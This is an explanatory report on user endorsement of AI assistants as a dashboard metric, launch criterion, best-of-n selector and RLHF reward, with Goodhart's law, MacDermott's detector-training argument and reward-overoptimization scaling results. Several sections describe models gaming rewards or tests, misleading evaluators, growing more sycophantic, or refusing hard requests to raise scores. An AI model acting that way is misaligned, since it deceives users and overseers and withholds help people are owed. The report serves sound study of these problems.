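# User endorsement of AI assistants as a monitoring metric and as a training reward

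## What is user endorsement, and in what ways can a developer use it?

User endorsement is a person's considered judgment that a use of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, or a habit of relying on one, was good for them. A developer cannot directly observe whether using an assistant does people good, but it can ask them some weeks later, when they have handed in the essay or had the difficult conversation and know at least part of how things turned out. Their answer at that point is called retrospective endorsement.

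Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, uses a similar idea. It defines acceptable reliance as reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and relying on Claude is then fine. The same reliance is not acceptable if the person has told Claude that they want to improve their own skills. Since the difference depends on the person's aims, it is reasonable to ask them. But Anthropic's standard concerns what someone would conclude after thinking the matter over, while a survey records the answer they actually give, perhaps in the few seconds they spend on a pop-up.

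Developers also have quicker signals, which are easy to confuse with endorsement. A thumbs-up records that the user liked a response on reading it, usually before acting on it. Even a careful rating given right after a task can differ from the user's judgment about having relied on the assistant. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 participants gave an AI agent (an assistant that takes actions such as sending messages or writing files) a series of tasks. After each task, they rated its work on seven five-point scales, including perceived success, and wrote comments. In the comments, the researchers found a pattern they named delegation regret, in which people rated the output a success but were sorry or uneasy that the agent had acted without their authorization. The sample is small and the pattern emerged from free text, so the study doesn't show how common such regret is, but it does show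 that the two judgments can differ.

Developers can observe return visits, but they have to guess at the judgment behind them. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because coming back shows that the product is useful enough to return to. That is often true, but people also return out of habit. Anthropic makes the same point when it contrasts friends we see because they add something to our lives with friends we see out of compulsion. Researchers who care about the difference ask about users' judgments and their intention to return separately. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), for instance, participants rated the quality of a response on one item and their likelihood of using the model again on another.

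The retrospective survey answer comes closest to endorsement but still falls short, because memory is unreliable and feelings about an outcome are hard to attribute to the AI. *PAUSE* (2026), a self-reflection questionnaire for people who hand some of their thinking to AI, includes a few questions on how often they now check facts or draft personal messages on their own, compared with before. Its designer calls such retrospective self-report "noisy and biased" and keeps these answers out of the tool's main readings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real use of language models can weaken people's control over their own decisions, counts regret only if the person ties it to having deferred to the AI, so a remark like "I'm so stupid" does not qualify. Gladness is also hard to attribute, since a student who is glad a month later may simply be glad that the exam went well.

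The developer ultimately wants to know whether using the assistant truly benefited the user. Nobody can measure this directly, so the survey answer serves as a proxy.

### One survey question, four uses

A developer could ask users a yes-or-no question, such as "Looking back a month, are you glad you relied on the assistant for this?", and use the share who say yes as the score.

The developer can use the score as a monitoring metric, which people record and read but which does not itself change the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine what the model writes. For example, staff might check a weekly chart of the score. If it falls from 74% to 66%, someone will probably investigate, and months later the investigation may lead to a change in the product. The score affects the assistant only through people, who weigh other things as well and may decide to do nothing.

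The score has more influence when a developer uses it to choose which of two or more trained models to release. Developers often make this choice with the help of an A/B test, in which users get one version or another at random. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company looked at in these tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of usage. A developer could add the invented question to that list, but would have to wait a month for the results. The people who approve launches would respond to the score once per launch. OpenAI, for example, counted five major updates to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in roughly the year to May 2025. The score would help decide which model is released, but it wouldn't change any model's weights.

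In best-of-n selection, the developer uses predicted endorsement to choose among individual responses. Users can't report today whether they will be glad of a response next month, so the developer needs a reward model, which learns from users' past judgments to predict which responses they will approve. For each request, the assistant generates n responses, perhaps 16, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Software does this at every request, without human involvement. The assistant's weights don't change, so switching off the selection immediately restores the old behavior. In a variant described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer trains the assistant on the top-scoring responses. This changes the weights, so it belongs with training.

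Developers can also use endorsement as a training reward, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The assistant then responds to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model reduces the need for human ratings, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes as costly, slow and inconsistent. In symbols, if R(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, training looks for the weights that maximize the expected value of R(x, y), where the assistant produces each y. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced the InstructGPT models, and *RRHF* (2023) lists the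 three steps used to train them: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, training of the reward model, and reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) points out that the responses scored in that last step come from the model being trained. The responses therefore change as the model does.

To turn endorsement into a training reward, the developer would train the reward model on answers to the survey question and use its predictions as R, probably alongside other signals. OpenAI did something similar with a quicker signal when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards for its April 2025 GPT-4o update, an update it withdrew within days. At every step of a training run, the training algorithm uses the score to update the model's weights. These changes affect every response to every user after training, including the large majority of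 users who never saw the survey.

Dashboards and launch decisions use users' actual answers, while best-of-n selection and training normally use a model's prediction of those answers, which is a less direct measure of true benefit. If a score works on a dashboard but fails as a reward, the cause may therefore be the stronger optimization pressure in training, the reward model's errors, or both.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

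The worry about the last use is known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Lambert credits the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 paper by K. Hoskin. Goodhart's wording suits a comparison of four uses much better, because pressure comes in degrees, whereas the popular version treats a measure as either a target or not.

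Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, described the idea with a simple formal model. A decision-maker cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and so accepts only states of the world in which M is at least some threshold c. Raising c is one way to apply more optimization pressure, meaning to favor high values of M more strongly. They then distinguished four ways the relationship between M and G can break down.

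In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest people are seldom the best players. Suppose a developer surveys users of many candidate models, and true benefit varies among the models as much as the survey's random error does, with the two independent and following bell curves. If the top model scores 6 points above average, its true benefit is expected to be only 3 points above average. It is still the right one to pick, although its score overstates its benefit. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable because no proxy is exact.

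The extremal form occurs when optimization pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. Today, users who are glad a month later that they relied on an assistant have mostly had their problem solved. But if the developer pushes the share of glad users towards 99%, the easiest way to get there may be an assistant that refuses every request with a fair chance of ending in disappointment. Nearly all the users who did rely on it are then glad, while people with hard problems get no help and never appear in the survey.

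In the causal form, the decision-maker intervenes on something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score length, and selecting on its scores then produces longer answers of the same quality. The same could happen with endorsement if users who describe their task clearly tend to get long answers and also tend to be glad afterwards. An assistant that learned to write long answers for everyone would then raise its predicted endorsement without helping users more.

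The adversarial form requires another party with its own aims. A product team whose bonuses depend on the endorsement chart might send the survey only to users who finished their task. This can happen even when endorsement is only tracked on a dashboard and no model is trained on it. The assistant could also be the other party if it became able to manipulate users' answers directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* mentions this possibility but sets it aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies. It warns that its results might not hold for stronger models.

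Manheim and Garrabrant add that the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law require only selection, whereas the causal form requires an intervention that changes how the proxy and the goal come about. Launch decisions and best-of-n sampling are both forms of selection, so Goodhart's law can affect them even though they don't change the model's weights.

### The claim

This report examines the claim that endorsement stays informative in the first three uses and loses its meaning in the last. "Loses its meaning" could mean either that optimizing the measure further stops helping the goal or that it harms the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the weak and strong Goodhart's laws, and proves that the outcome depends on the gap between measure and goal, especially on how often that gap is very large. If very large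 gaps are not especially rare, further optimization can harm the goal.

It is reasonable to call endorsement informative if, of two models or two responses, the one with the higher endorsement score tends to bring users more true benefit. Requiring the score to show the exact size of the benefit would rule out every proxy, because under the regressional form of Goodhart's law every apparent gain is a little larger than the true gain.

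The claim is that the ranking holds as long as a developer uses endorsement only for dashboards, launch decisions or best-of-n selection, but that once the developer uses the same score as a reward in reinforcement learning, the ranking holds only up to some amount of training. After that, the score would keep rising while true benefit levels off (the weak outcome) or falls (the strong outcome).

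Either half of this claim could be wrong independently. The first is wrong if a series of launches, or best-of-n with a large n, can favor responses that users endorse but that leave them worse off. The second is wrong if training on endorsement keeps benefiting users for as long as developers train on it in practice. Both halves also assume that retrospective endorsement tracks true benefit reasonably well before anyone optimizes for it.

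## Why might a measure stay informative when it selects models but not when it trains them?

Training usually applies more optimization pressure than choosing among finished models, but that alone would make it only riskier, not different in kind. The claim that a measure can stay informative under selection but not under training is stronger if training also affects the measure in a way that selection does not. AI safety researchers have debated this for a different proxy, tests for misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend). The best-known argument for a difference in kind is Matt MacDermott's Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (March 2025).

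### Passing a test and learning to pass it

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of ideas for training an AI, most of them bad. If the developer picks an idea at random, the resulting model has a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But the test is easy to game, because every misaligned model that fails it has nearly the same weights as some misaligned model that passes.

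Suppose the developer uses the test only after training. It trains a model, tests it, discards it if it fails, and tries another idea from the list until a model passes. Out of 1,000 such models, about 100 would be aligned and 900 misaligned. Ninety of the aligned models and 90 of the misaligned ones would pass, so by Bayes' rule a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The test is easy to game, but that doesn't matter here because no step in the process rewards a model for gaming it.

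Now suppose the developer puts the test into training and penalizes the model whenever it fails. When an idea would have led to a misaligned model that fails, a small change to the weights is enough to avoid the penalty without changing the model's aims. Almost every model then passes, so a pass carries no information, and the chance that a passing model is aligned is back at about 10%. The 50% follows mathematically from the setup, but MacDermott presents the 10% as a judgment about what training would probably do.

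He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and who both test for this by asking for a translation of one sentence. Alice stops people in the street, and the first person who can translate the sentence really does speak French. Bob puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize, so a passer-by who speaks no French gets the translation from ChatGPT and collects the money. Alice conditions on a pass, meaning that she picks from people who would have passed anyway. Bob's poster gives people a reason to find a way to pass, so he learns very little when someone does.

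The name a developer gives its procedure is a poor guide to whether the procedure selects models or trains them. In one experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers deliberately gave models a flaw, then trained each model on those of its own responses that a separate reward model favored. The procedure reduced emergent misalignment, a broad pattern of bad behavior that can follow from training on a narrow bad task, in 15 of 20 runs, though only by half a percentage point on average. It also systematically amplified sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Choosing responses resembles Alice's method, but this procedure is closer to Bob's because it trains the model on the chosen responses.

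### The same argument about endorsement

A developer using endorsement wants healthy reliance, meaning that people mostly rely on the assistant in ways that benefit them. Suppose one in ten of the developer's training ideas would produce such an assistant. The developer puts each candidate through the one-month survey and keeps it only if at least 75% of the users who answer say they are glad. If 90% of the healthy candidates and 10% of the others pass, a candidate that passes has a 50% chance of being healthy. Since 18% of candidates pass, the developer should expect to try five or six to get one that does.

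If the developer trains on predicted endorsement instead, the result depends on how easy it is to raise the score without changing how people rely on the assistant. The assistant might end every task with a warm summary of what the user has achieved, or give the user credit for the assistant's own work. If such small changes can lift an unhealthy assistant over 75%, MacDermott's argument also applies here and the survey becomes useless. It is unclear whether they can, since a warm closing line may have little effect on how someone feels a month later. The 10% figure is therefore less certain for endorsement than for a test that, by assumption, any model can game.

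Selection also helps only as much as the test distinguishes good candidates from bad ones. MacDermott acknowledges this with an example in which 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. A pass then raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. The ratio of the two pass rates, called the likelihood ratio, is 9 in his main example, where aligned models pass 90% of the time and misaligned models pass 10% of the time.

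A survey could plausibly have a likelihood ratio near 2, since many people will be glad for reasons that have little to do with the assistant. It would then be exactly as informative under selection as it was before, but only weakly informative in both cases. One remedy raised in the discussion of the post is to combine several tests whose errors are independent. Four such tests with a ratio of 2 each would have a joint ratio of 16, and a candidate that passed all four would have about a 14% chance of being healthy, up from 1%.

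### What the argument assumes

The 50% result holds only if candidates turn out well or badly independently of one another, selection uses a pass mark rather than picking the highest score, and the pass rates stay at 90% and 10%.

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. Commenters on the post objected that all the ideas come from one community with shared beliefs, so probably either many of them work or hardly any do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the developer's list leads to healthy reliance and a 90% chance that none does. A developer that keeps trying until something passes will eventually get a pass either way, so its final model leads to healthy reliance only 10% of the time, as if it had never run the survey. It can do better by counting failures. A candidate that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of leading to healthy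 reliance, but the chance is 10% if it passes after one failure and about 1% after two.

Launch candidates are usually similar, often sharing a base model, most of their training data and the team that built them. If one fosters unhealthy reliance, the others probably do too. Endorsement can still help the developer choose among them, but a candidate that passes after several others have failed should not reassure anyone much.

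A developer can set a pass mark, though in practice it will often prefer the candidate with the highest score. MacDermott acknowledges this and adds that developers also use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which makes real validation (testing a model on something kept out of its training) more like a search than random draws. He still thinks validation is much closer to random draws than training is, and points out that overfitting to validation data is a far smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data. How quickly a survey becomes less informative when it is reused on many candidates is a question about launch decisions.

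Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model a measured score as U = X + V, where V is the true value and X is the error. They study the average V among candidates with U above a threshold t as t rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so, and true value has much thinner tails, then almost every candidate above a very high threshold got there through a huge error. The average true value of these candidates is no better than that of candidates picked at random. If the error has sufficiently light tails and is independent of a true value that has no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising with the threshold. A developer can therefore make a measure uninformative without any training, by selecting hard enough on a measure whose errors are heavy-tailed enough.

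Random survey error should not cause this kind of problem. If 2,000 people answer for each candidate and about 75% say yes, chance moves the share by about one percentage point, and large deviations are extremely rare. The share also can't exceed 100%, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome in training.

The systematic errors are more worrying because they are probably not independent of true benefit. For example, an assistant that does more of people's work for them may leave them more satisfied but less skilled. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption and found that dependence does not change the nature of the Goodhart effect when both the goal and the error have light tails. They also constructed a case with heavy-tailed error in which further optimization harms the goal.

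These results favor accepting any model that passes a modest threshold over picking the one with the highest score. *Embedded Agency* suggests using Bayes' rule to correct for the regressional form of Goodhart's law, because someone who knows how noisy a proxy is can discount its scores to match. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because the change in behavior is sharp. A developer that accepts any candidate scoring above 75% is mostly choosing among typical assistants. If it picks the top scorer out of hundreds, it is more likely to get an unusual assistant that users endorse for unusual reasons.

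### Do the pass rates shift?

Even a very cautious developer still has to assume that the pass rates stay the same. The figures of 90% and 10% describe candidates that nobody has trained to pass. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how such rates change when a model trains on a stand-in for human approval. Their models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs, and the researchers could check the right answer in both tasks. For questions, the reward came from a reward model trained on human judgments. For programs, it came from passing the two simplest available tests, which approximated how people check code. The team then paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers to questions within three minutes, and 10 programming students to judge the programs within ten.

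After training, the evaluators approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although correctness barely improved. Approval rose more for answers that were wrong both before and after training, from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the two question-answering setups, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. In MacDermott's terms, these are the pass rates of bad candidates. Even if the evaluators had approved every correct answer, the likelihood ratio in the first setup would have been only 2.4 before training and 1.5 after. When the researchers rewarded the models for correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the shift.

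But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found bugs that they think may explain much of the effect. In the question-answering experiments, the reward model never saw the passage the question was about, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but had no good way to reward it for being right. The code also cut the passages given to the model in training so short that roughly 86 to 88% of the examples did not contain enough information to answer. When the three researchers fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

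The experiments are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. They are better evidence about training with a reward computed without access to the right answer, and a reward model for endorsement would partly have the same limitation. It would be trained on judgments from users who know how things turned out, but it would score a new response from the conversation alone, without information about the following month. It would have to give similar scores to two conversations that look alike, even if one ended badly for the user. Training could then favor surface features common to conversations that turned out well.

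The pass rates can also shift when the survey itself never enters training. The 2026 post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that a proxy for good behavior is much more useful for evaluation if developers keep it out of training. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.) The post adds that this is a matter of degree, which depends on how much the failures of the evaluation measure overlap with the failures of whatever the developer did train on.

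Developers already train assistants on people's immediate reactions, and whatever earns an undeserved thumbs-up today may also earn some undeserved endorsement in a month. This training can therefore distort an endorsement survey somewhat, even if the survey is never used as a reward. The survey should still be more informative than a second thumbs-up score, because people answer it knowing things they didn't know when they clicked.

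### When training on the proxy can still win

A reply to MacDermott on the Alignment Forum accepts his arithmetic but not the conclusion that a developer should always keep a good test out of training. Its argument rests on the odds form of Bayes' rule. If A stands for "aligned" and T for "passed the test", then

odds(A given T) = [P(T given A) / P(T given not A)] × odds(A).

The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds, meaning the odds before the test. This holds however the model is trained, but both factors depend on the training. In MacDermott's example, training changes only the likelihood ratio, which falls from 9 to 1, while the base rate stays at 10%. The reply is that training on a proxy might also raise the base rate, because the easiest way to satisfy the proxy is sometimes to have the property itself.

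Without training on the survey, the prior odds of healthy reliance are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so the formula gives a candidate that passes even odds of healthy reliance. Training that makes the survey less informative matches those odds only if it raises the prior odds by the same factor by which it lowers the likelihood ratio.

| Likelihood ratio after training on the survey | Share of healthy candidates needed to match 50% |
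|---|---|
| 9 (the survey is as good as before) | 10% |
| 4.5 | 18% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 1 (the survey is useless) | 50% |

If training makes the survey useless, it has to raise the prior odds ninefold to break even, from 1:9 to 1:1, so that half of all candidates are healthy before the survey. A flawed reward seems unlikely to achieve that. But if the likelihood ratio falls only to 3, training gives better results once more than a quarter of the candidates are healthy, which is much more plausible.

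The result also depends on the other rewards used in training. The reply notes that a small bonus for passing changes little if the other rewards push ten times harder in some direction. This weakens the part of MacDermott's argument that relies on passing and failing models having similar weights, since training will not necessarily take the short route between them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes a related point, partly by quoting the researcher Neel Nanda, that all training applies optimization pressure to some proxy for what developers want. A developer that refuses to train on endorsement will normally still train on thumbs-up clicks and quick comparisons. If those rewards currently favor flattery that people later regret, adding endorsement could considerably raise the share of healthy candidates. The post leans toward training on some proxies, provided that they are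 strong and varied, and cites a few experiments in which this improved behavior instead of only hiding the bad behavior. But it presents this as a best guess and warns that training on a proxy also partly selects for misbehavior that the proxy misses.

Budget also matters, because with an 18% pass rate, a developer that can train only three candidates has a 45% chance that at least one will pass. If it will release a model regardless, the base rate matters more than the quality of the survey, and that favors training on it. A developer with time for many candidates can use the survey on trial runs to learn which training ideas foster healthy reliance and drop the others. According to the reply, this is better than blind resampling because the developer learns something from each failure.

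If bad candidates pass a test more often than good ones, the likelihood ratio is below 1 and selection makes things worse, even though no one has trained on the measure. Immediate ratings may have this problem in some areas. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports experiments on conflicts between people, in which 1,604 participants took part. They rated a sycophantic assistant's responses about 9% higher in quality than those of a less flattering one. The sycophantic responses also made them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Willingness to repair fell by 10% in live conversations about their own conflicts and by 28% in hypothetical ones. A launch decision based on those ratings would favor the worse assistant.

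The study did not ask people weeks later whether they were glad of the advice, and some of them might have changed their minds by then. If they had not, the survey would also have a likelihood ratio below 1, and the developer could not tell from its scores alone. After training on endorsement, when nearly every candidate passes, the scores also cannot show whether training has raised the share of healthy candidates or only the share that pass. To find out, the developer would need another measure that it had kept out of training.

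## What happens to the true score as a model is optimized against a proxy?

Researchers can build such a held-out measure into an experiment. They let a large reward model stand in for the users and treat its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. They then train a smaller reward model on the large model's judgments, optimize a language model against the smaller model's scores, called proxy scores, and track both. Because the language model is never optimized directly against the gold score, that score shows whether it is improving by the large model's standard.

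*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) found that the gold score, its stand-in for the true score, at first rises along with the proxy score, then flattens and falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The paper calls this last stage overoptimization. Most later work on the question starts from these results.

### The experiment

The language model had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and answered the kinds of prompts that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers made 100,000 comparisons by sampling pairs of responses to the same prompt and always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of these and used the rest to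 check how well the proxies predicted the gold model's preferences. Human comparisons would have cost too much, since the effects are small and a smooth curve takes many measurements.

They then optimized the language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning with PPO. They shifted the scores so that the unoptimized model averaged zero, and scaled the gold score so that one unit equaled one standard deviation.

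For the endorsement survey, the gold model stands for the users who answer a month later, and the proxy stands for the reward model that a developer trains to predict their answers.

### Two curves with a peak

To draw the curves, the researchers needed to say how far optimization had moved the language model from where it began. They used KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same responses:

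KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Here Q is the original model, P is the optimized one, and the sum runs over all possible responses x. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if training changes nothing. If a model gives two responses equally often and training makes it always give the first, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If training makes it give the first 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 nats.

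KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the researchers wrote their results in terms of its square root, d. For best-of-n selection, the average gold score R followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α reflects how much the gold score gains per unit of distance, and β reflects how quickly that gain shrinks. The researchers found these formulas by trying different forms, not by deriving them from theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated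 worse.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

The table shows both curves with invented constants, using α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. The numbers are illustrative, but the curves have the shapes that the researchers found.

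| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 12 | 144 | – | 1.24 |
| 20 | 400 | – | 0.02 |

Under the best-of-n formula, the gain in true score falls back to zero at twice the distance at which it peaks. The reinforcement learning curve is much flatter near its peak. In the example, a run that continues to 144 nats, past the peak at 55, still keeps about 84% of the maximum gain.

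The proxy score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watches only the proxy cannot tell that the true score has peaked. One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

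### What moves the peak

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, which declined more slowly under optimization. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. This let them predict the highest gold score reachable with a proxy of a given size.

More data also helped, but only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences, and optimizing against them achieved little. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times did not help, but using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially. A developer that wants to predict endorsement should therefore check how many people answered the survey, since extra passes over a small set of answers won't make up for a shortage.

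The researchers compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started out better and so gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This might suggest that more capable assistants are no better at exploiting a flawed reward, but a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence for that. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of how alignment problems change with model size, compares this result with earlier work on other reinforcement learning tasks, in which more capable agents often reached higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards than less capable ones.

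Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's KL divergence from its starting point grows. In these experiments, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence reached, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warned that this finding could depend heavily on their training settings.

Later work gives the KL penalty a somewhat larger role. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers trained several proxies and optimized a conservative combination of their scores, such as the lowest. This removed overoptimization with best-of-n but only reduced it with PPO, where they had to add a small KL penalty to remove the rest. However, they chose the penalty size that gave the best final performance, which a developer with only a proxy can't measure.

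### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n compared

Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to have the same effect on the gold score. Best-of-n picks among responses from the original model, so its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the model the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

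KL divergence is useful for comparing two runs of the same method but misleading for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without changing the proxy or gold score. A very small but well-aimed change can also alter behavior a great deal. Reinforcement learning's gold score peaks at a much larger KL divergence, but this doesn't show that it is safer.

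The proxy score is a better measure of how far a model has been optimized, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning both target it directly. At the same proxy score, their gold scores look much more alike. Reinforcement learning initially needs a somewhat larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaks higher than best-of-n's.

This counts against a sharp division between selecting on a score and training on it. In this experiment the damage to the true score depended mostly on how far optimization had raised the proxy score, and at its best point training did better than selection. But the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show whether training teaches a model to pass a test without having the property it tests for. Training can also raise the proxy score much further than sampling more responses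 can.

### Why random error alone cannot make the gold score fall

Any proxy contains some error, and it is tempting to treat the falling gold score as a simple consequence of that. Gao and colleagues showed why this explanation fails. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, and that both are normally distributed. Among responses with proxy score s, the average gold score is

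E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The last factor is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the gold score. If the noise has as much variance as the gold score, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy, as in the earlier example of choosing among many assistants. If the noise has three times as much variance, the gold score rises by a quarter as much. When the noise is normal, the factor shrinks as the noise grows but stays above zero, so a higher proxy score always means a higher gold score on average.

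A constant bias can't make the proxy score rise while the true score falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes this point about language models that act as judges during reinforcement learning. A judge that is always two points too generous shifts its whole curve up by two points, which doesn't change whether the curve rises or falls.

The fall must therefore have another cause, which Gao and colleagues think is mainly the extremal form of Goodhart's law. As optimization proceeds, the language model writes responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores for them become unreliable. On this reading, noise explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start, and unfamiliar responses explain the β term, which eventually lowers the gold score. The researchers offered this as an interpretation and didn't test it separately.

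### Errors with heavy tails

If the errors aren't normally distributed, the outcome can be much worse. Kwa and colleagues studied training with a KL penalty when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. They proved that for any such reward, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model.

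Suppose, for example, that the original model's rewards average zero and that one response in t³ gets a reward above t. A new policy behaves like the original 99% of the time, and the other 1% of its responses get rewards above 1,000. Its average reward is about 10 or more. The original model gave such responses once in a billion, but because the new policy also gives them rarely, its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.15 nats. If instead one response in 100,000 gets a reward above a million, the average is still about 10 or more, but the divergence falls to roughly 0.0003 nats. Rarer and more extreme cheating can therefore raise the average reward just as much with less divergence from the original model.

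If extreme rewards instead turned up once in eᵗ responses, both policies would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and the KL penalty would work as intended. In the heavy-tailed case, the model hardly changes apart from a few absurd responses, so its true value can stay the same while its reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. As with selection, this doesn't happen when errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true value. Relaxing the KL penalty then makes the true value grow without limit.

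They then checked two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the rewards were approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for text sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search all possible texts, and they warn that future rewards could have heavier tails.

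Developers could also prevent unlimited reward inflation by replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that this works for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Developers don't need this safeguard if the reward is the predicted probability that a user will be glad, because that probability is bounded, as the survey share is. They lose that protection if they train on the log-odds of the probability, which have no upper limit.

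### Errors that depend on quality

The finding of light tails is hard to reconcile with the fall in gold scores in the 2022 experiment, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in that experiment were not independent of quality. A policy that seeks responses with large positive errors may be favoring features that make responses worse. Kwa and colleagues also suggest that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

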